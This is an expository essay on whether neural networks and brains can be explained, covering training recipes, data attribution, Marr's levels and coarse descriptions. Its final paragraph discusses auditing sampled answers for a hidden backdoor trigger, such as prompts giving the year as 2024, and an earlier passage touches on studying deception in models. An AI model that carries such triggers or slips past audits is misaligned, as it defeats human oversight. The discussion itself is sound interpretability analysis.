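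Serre and Pavlick accept that a network that only predicts the brain replaces one black box with another. They propose studying how the network works and using the findings to form hypotheses about the brain. For example, researchers have found that adding one direction to a language model's activations makes it answer "good" with its opposite, "bad", and that adding another makes it answer with the Spanish "bueno". If human brains represent relations between concepts in a similar way, simple arithmetic on recordings of brain activity should recover those relations too. Such a hypothesis could lead to a useful experiment even if it is false of the brain.

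Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* describes a step of this kind, taken by Microsoft and three universities. The researchers started with models that predict how each patch of a person's cortex responds to language. They found the phrases with the strongest predicted response in one patch, and had a language model summarise them in a few words, such as "food preparation". A language model then wrote new stories on that theme, and three people read them in the scanner. The explanation passed if the patch responded more to those passages than to ordinary text.

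Many did, most reliably where the original prediction was most stable. The method also distinguished three neighbouring place-responsive areas that researchers had often treated as alike. One of them, the retrosplenial cortex, responds more strongly to names such as Tokyo or Connecticut than to places in general. A label like "food preparation" is still only an input-output law for one patch, and three people are a small sample. But Chirimuuta's trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility applies to a single model, and scientists can use several. Here the researchers used an accurate model to find an intelligible description, so they didn't have to choose between the two.

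### What researchers can do to a network but not to a brain

The mouse recordings came from 621,733 units, but many were mixtures of several cells. Only 75,708 were clearly single neurons, or about 545 for each of the 139 mice. A mouse brain has roughly 70 million neurons, so the researchers isolated fewer than one in 100,000 per mouse on average. In a language model, researchers can record every activation for every token.

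Nobody can repeat an experiment on a brain exactly either, because the animal changes as it is tested. The mice became slower and less accurate towards the end of a session, and whenever the pattern began to favour the other side, they took five to ten trials to adjust. One group of Lashley's rats, with injuries to between 6 and 9 per cent of the cortex, did better after the operation than before, which Thomas thought might be due to the extra practice. A network with fixed weights doesn't get tired or learn from the test, and gives essentially the same activations whenever it receives the same input.

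The greatest difference between brains and artificial networks is how freely researchers can alter them. A surgeon can remove a piece of a rat's cortex only once, and needs another rat, with a different brain, to test a different injury. Researchers could disable all sixteen combinations of units in the landing-light network, restoring it after each test. Jonas and Kording chose a simulated chip partly because they could alter it just as freely.

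With this freedom, researchers can correct conclusions that otherwise look safe. Neuroscientists have long debated "grandmother neurons", cells that fire only when someone sees their grandmother or another particular person. Grace Lindsay's team found similar units in an image network, each responding only to certain objects. Recording only these responses would have suggested that the units contributed to the network's overall ability to recognise things. But according to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*, the team traced the flow of information and found that the units had nothing to do with that ability.

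Complete access to a system isn't enough to explain it, as the microprocessor example shows. But when researchers fail to explain a network, they can at least rule out missing data as the reason.

An experiment on a network can sometimes also suggest what to look for in a brain. Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained a network to recognise 450 kinds of object and the faces of 1,700 celebrities. Disabling some of its units harmed only its recognition of faces, and disabling others harmed only its recognition of objects. They then trained a network to classify food as well. They expected no such separation for food, because nobody knew of a food area in the visual cortex, but the network developed one. Other teams have since found areas of the human brain that specialise in food.

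## What can be explained if the finished system cannot be summarised?

Katharina Dobs and her colleagues hadn't expected units specialised for food, but they knew where the units had come from, because they had chosen the network's pictures, task and learning rule. So researchers can explain something about a network before they can say what its parts do. Even if nobody ever writes a short account of a finished brain or language model, researchers could still explain how it came to be, describe it at a coarser level than units and weights, or explain one answer at a time.

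### The recipe without the contents

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that anyone can briefly summarise what a trained network has learned, because the world it learned from is so detailed. They propose explaining what produced that knowledge instead: the architecture (how the units are arranged), the objective (the score that training is meant to improve) and the learning rule (how each example changes the weights). A description of all three fits on a few pages. Engineers who know them can change the design and train a network for another task, whereas someone who has only the finished weights can do little with them beyond the original task.

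They recommend the same approach to neuroscientists, and they see a reason for hope in the size of the human genome. It has about three billion pairs of letters with four possibilities each, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. An adult brain has at least 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, which leaves less than one bit for every 10,000 connections. Genes therefore can't list the wiring. They can only specify how a brain grows and how experience changes it, and those rules may be short enough to understand. This limit is loose, since much of the genome is repetitive and nobody knows how much information the stretches between genes carry. It also leaves out whatever the egg cell contributes by reading the DNA.

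For artificial networks, a recipe can even be a lossless description of the inside. The weights of the network that adds modulo 113 take up 7.3 million bits. A script that defines the network, generates the sums, fixes the random starting weights and runs the training might take 100 lines, or about 30,000 bits. On the same hardware, it would reproduce every weight exactly. This refutes a literal reading of the third step of the five-step argument, that no description of the inside is shorter than the inside. But nobody would learn about the clocks by reading the script, so a short description can still leave the procedure unexplained.

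The recipe for a language model is short only if it leaves out the training text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, count 4.6 trillion tokens in the training data of one fully open model with 32 billion weights. At 15 bits a token and 16 bits a weight, the data is about 135 times as large as the weights. Compressed to a fifth of its size, it would still be about 27 times as large. Without the data, no one can work out from the recipe what the model knows about a particular subject, such as balloons.

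Lillicrap and Kording concede that the finished network has no usable summary, but they don't accept that a list of inputs and outputs is the best explanation left. Their proposal resembles Skinner's in that he also looked for the causes of behaviour in the animal's history. Unlike his account, though, a learning rule describes what happens inside the system.

### Predicting abilities before they appear

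If the training recipe is a good explanation, people should be able to use it to predict something about the finished model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, think researchers should ask why a model developed a behaviour and not only why it gave a certain output, because an account of training would apply to every model trained the same way. They admit that such predictions have had little success so far. Developers can predict a model's loss fairly accurately before training, from its size and the available computing power, but they can seldom predict its biases, its robustness or what it will memorise.

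One ability whose arrival researchers can predict is completing "Aunt" with "Sally" because "Sally" followed "Aunt" earlier in the text. The attention heads that do this, called induction heads, form abruptly, early in training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted an equation for how much text a model has read by then:

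tokens read = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the number of passages the training program processes before each change to the weights, and C is the length of each passage in tokens. The heads should appear after about 46 million tokens with 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, and after about 407 million with 512 such passages. The predicted and observed points at which the heads appeared had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion weights, and the model's size made no significant difference. The heads never formed in the models trained on passages of 16 tokens or fewer.

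This is a success for explaining the recipe, but the researchers obtained the exponents by fitting past runs rather than deriving them from a theory of learning. The equation also predicts only when a model begins to copy patterns, not what it will write.

### Tracing an answer to its training data

To explain a particular output by a model's training, researchers have to find the text responsible. OLMoTrace searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of a model's training data for exact matches with its reply, and takes about four and a half seconds. When the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the search found the same words in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the matching document caused the reply.

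Language models copy little of what they write word for word from their training data. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, prompted three open models with ordinary sentences and searched the models' full training data. The longest stretch that each output shared with the data averaged 13 to 18 tokens. At most 0.03% of outputs were complete copies of 50 tokens or more. The models copied much more when they received no prompt, but most of the copied text was software licences, code and templates. So these models don't work like Ned Block's imagined machine, which finds a stored conversation and reads out the next line.

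The copied parts may not be the important ones either. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), which studies an open model's moral judgements, also uses *OLMoTrace*'s method. About 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in the decision. But a decision is presumably only a few words long, so it would contain few copied tokens anyway.

To find out which hours in last winter's log made the thermostat box light the boiler at 19.5 degrees, the householder could delete one hour, retrain the box and see how its behaviour changes. But she would have to retrain it once for every hour. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, instead work backwards through a single training run to calculate how much a model's output would change if a given example counted slightly less. They predict the effect of deleting many examples by adding up the separate effects.

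They tested this on Gemma-2B, a small language model, by repeatedly removing a random 1% of the data used to fine-tune it. Their predictions of its loss on test questions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses after retraining, while two earlier methods did no better than chance. The predictions get worse as more data is removed, because the effects of removing each example no longer simply add together. Explaining each output takes three to five times as much computing as the training run. The method also holds the randomness of training fixed, so it explains one model, not what the same training procedure would usually produce.

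Repetition in the training data can also make it harder to trace a model's answers to their sources. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so that they knew which documents were responsible for each answer. A standard method called TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents when one document stated each fact, but fewer than 10% when fifty documents stated it in different words. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout.

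Part of the failure came from how the scores were calculated. Tracing methods usually multiply each token's contribution by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives that token. If the model has learned a fact and gives it a probability of 0.99, the token that states the fact counts for only a hundredth of its full value, and averaging over the document dilutes it further with irrelevant words. Yu and colleagues dropped this factor and kept only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. Even with better scoring, there may be no single document that taught the model a fact, because if fifty documents state it, deleting any one of them may change nothing.

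How well researchers can change a model through its training data depends heavily on whether they target whole documents or individual tokens. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues, who looked for the training text that made a small model toxic. Removing the highest-scoring tenth of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33%, but also made the model's general predictions 21% worse on a standard measure. When the researchers instead penalised about 2% of individual tokens during training, toxicity fell four- to tenfold. Matlin and colleagues add that even a change that works doesn't prove the explanation that prompted it.

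A successful trace is an explanation by Woodward's standard because it shows how the output would have differed with different training data. But it doesn't show what will happen if someone changes the prompt or disables a unit. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, try to cover both kinds of change by tracing which training examples formed a particular attention head or feature. They check the result by removing or adding those examples during training.

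### Marr's levels

Explaining a system at a higher level means ignoring most of its parts. David Marr distinguished three levels, which *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it might represent prices as decimal numbers, add the last digits first and carry. At the implementational level, it does this with gears or with a chip.

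The levels are partly independent. Claude 3.5 Haiku also adds, for example, but without carrying. He and colleagues think that most research on networks has focused on implementation and neglected the other levels. To study deception, they would first ask what counts as a lie for a model and what circumstances lead to one, then how the model represents the truth alongside what it intends to say, and only then which units are involved.

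Engineers chose a language model's chips, arithmetic and objective, but training changes none of these, so researchers have to find the three levels separately for each ability.

### When a coarse description is worth having

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for coarse descriptions in *Real Patterns* (1991). A pattern is real if some description of the data that uses it is shorter than a dot-by-dot record, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His example was a set of black and white bars printed with random errors. Suppose the picture has 900 dots, so an exact record takes 900 bits. If one dot in a hundred is wrong, describing the bars and listing the errors takes a little over 73 bits. If one in four is wrong, the list of errors alone takes about 730 bits, so the description is not much shorter than the exact record. If half are wrong, the list takes all 900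 bits, and the pattern is no longer real by this test.

Dennett also used the Game of Life, a grid of squares in which an "on" square stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and an "off" square turns on if exactly three are. One group of five squares, called a glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict at once that it will move 250 squares in 1,000 steps. Applying the basic rule to just the 25 squares around the glider would take 25,000 calculations. The shortcut fails if the glider hits something, and the observer then has to apply the basic rule again.

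Dennett was mainly interested in beliefs, which he thought were patterns of this kind, and experiments on language models can test this idea. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds on forty new stories in which a character holds a false belief. "It keeps track of what people believe" is a short description that covers most of those results. But an earlier model, GPT-3.5, went wrong when a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" was transparent, because it answered as if the character couldn't see the popcorn. Other researchers found that stating that people can see what is in a transparent bag removed many such errors. Adding that the models often don't work out what people can see therefore makes the description cover many of the exceptions. The description still leaves out how the models track beliefs, if they do.

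Coarse accounts can also be precise enough to make numerical predictions. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) treats a transformer as if it weighed several strategies for a task, preferring those that fit the data well and aren't too complicated. In controlled experiments, this account predicted the model's next tokens almost perfectly throughout training without using its weights. A behaviourist could accept the account as an input-output law, but it also includes a hypothesis about why that law changes during training.

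The third step of the argument doesn't apply to an account at this level, because the account isn't meant to cover what every part contributes. Researchers can still only learn whether a given network has such an account by finding one and counting its exceptions.

### Directions in place of parts

The AI Frontiers commentary recommends representation engineering, a practical version of this approach. Researchers look for a pattern across many units that correlates with some property, such as honesty, then read or change that pattern. For the thermostat box, they could average each of the four units' activations over frosty hours and over mild hours, then subtract the mild averages from the frosty ones. The four resulting numbers form a direction. Adding them to the activations on a mild day should make the box behave as if there were frost, even if no single unit's activation indicates frost.

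Hendrycks and Hiscott describe using such methods to make models more honest and harder to attack, but they give no measurements. Smith and colleagues provide measurements for the part that reads a model's internal activations, using a linear probe to detect harmful requests.

Reading a direction doesn't show that the model uses it. In the small networks that judged motion and colour, the direction that best predicted the motion signal had little effect on their answers, so relying on reading alone would have led to the wrong explanation. The argument's conclusion doesn't apply to representation engineering, which involves examining the model's internals and testing what is found there, but its defenders concede that they won't get a step-by-step account.

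### What would play the part of temperature?

People who hope for a coarse account often compare the system to a gas. Lillicrap and Kording rejected that comparison partly because atoms are interchangeable and nerve cells aren't. But the units of an artificial network are interchangeable in one sense. If someone swaps two of the thermostat box's first four units, along with all their connections, the box behaves exactly as before. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, explain that theorists use this by imagining layers with infinitely many units. They can then describe what share of the units has which weights, without tracking individual units.

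However, the population may be complicated. In a gas, collisions keep redistributing the molecules' speeds until they follow a standard curve, which for a given gas depends only on temperature. Training can instead separate a network's units into groups. Simon and colleagues show a network of 200 units learning to imitate a network of three. With one setting its weights hardly moved, but with another they gathered around the directions of the three units it was imitating. The population could then be summarised briefly, but only because the task was simple. A network that learns about balloons, clowns and thousands of other things presumably divides into many more groups, all of which a description would have to include. Forgetting therefore matters more to the gas analogy than interchangeability does, because a network is useful only if it keeps traces of its past, which a gas soon loses.

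Some network quantities do behave like temperature. A language model's loss falls as a power law in computing power, amount of data and number of weights. Another example is the curvature of the loss. If a single weight is at a distance x from its best value, in a valley with curvature s, the training program moves it by the learning rate η times the slope, sx, so its new distance is (1 − ηs)x. If η is 0.1 and s is 15, the weight overshoots but ends up half as far away. If s is 25, it ends up one and a half times as far away and keeps getting further. The limit is s = 2/η, or 20 in this case. In experiments with three kinds of image network, the sharpest curvature rose during training to about 2/η and then stayed close to that value.

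These laws are short and hold for networks that nobody can otherwise summarise. But they concern training and average performance, and most coarse statistics follow no simple law. People often want to know which questions a model will get wrong, and the loss doesn't predict that. The gas law likewise doesn't predict which molecule will hit the wall next, but people rarely need to know.

### One case at a time

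Researchers can ask why a model gave a certain answer, or how it closes a bracket, just as accident investigators can explain why one aircraft crashed without a theory of every flight. This means accepting that nobody will get a summary of the finished system, even by combining these accounts. Rao's result for limited regions supports this approach, which is consistent with the third step of the argument because that step is about the whole system.

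Attribution graphs are the most developed form of this strategy, though they worked on only about a quarter of prompts. Some of the accounts overlap. For example, one addition feature also helped the model date a journal citation. A study by Tigges and colleagues, cited by Biderman and colleagues, followed circuits through training and across models of different sizes, and found that the broad mechanisms stayed much the same. But most studies of circuits examine one model at one point in training. Sparse autoencoders that start from different random numbers can also find different features, so two accounts of the same answer may not use the same features.

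The serious weakness is that researchers explain only the answers they think to ask about. Choosing answers at random helps, because someone who explains 300 of them and finds no hidden trigger at work can be 95% confident that a trigger affects fewer than 1% of answers to prompts of that kind. For a model that writes a million answers a day, that still allows nearly 10,000 bad ones. This limit also holds only if the researcher can explain every answer in the sample. If the method works on only a quarter of prompts, the trigger could be at work in the other three quarters. Even explaining every sampled answer would give no assurance about prompts of a kind that was not sampled, such as the first ones to give the year as 2024.
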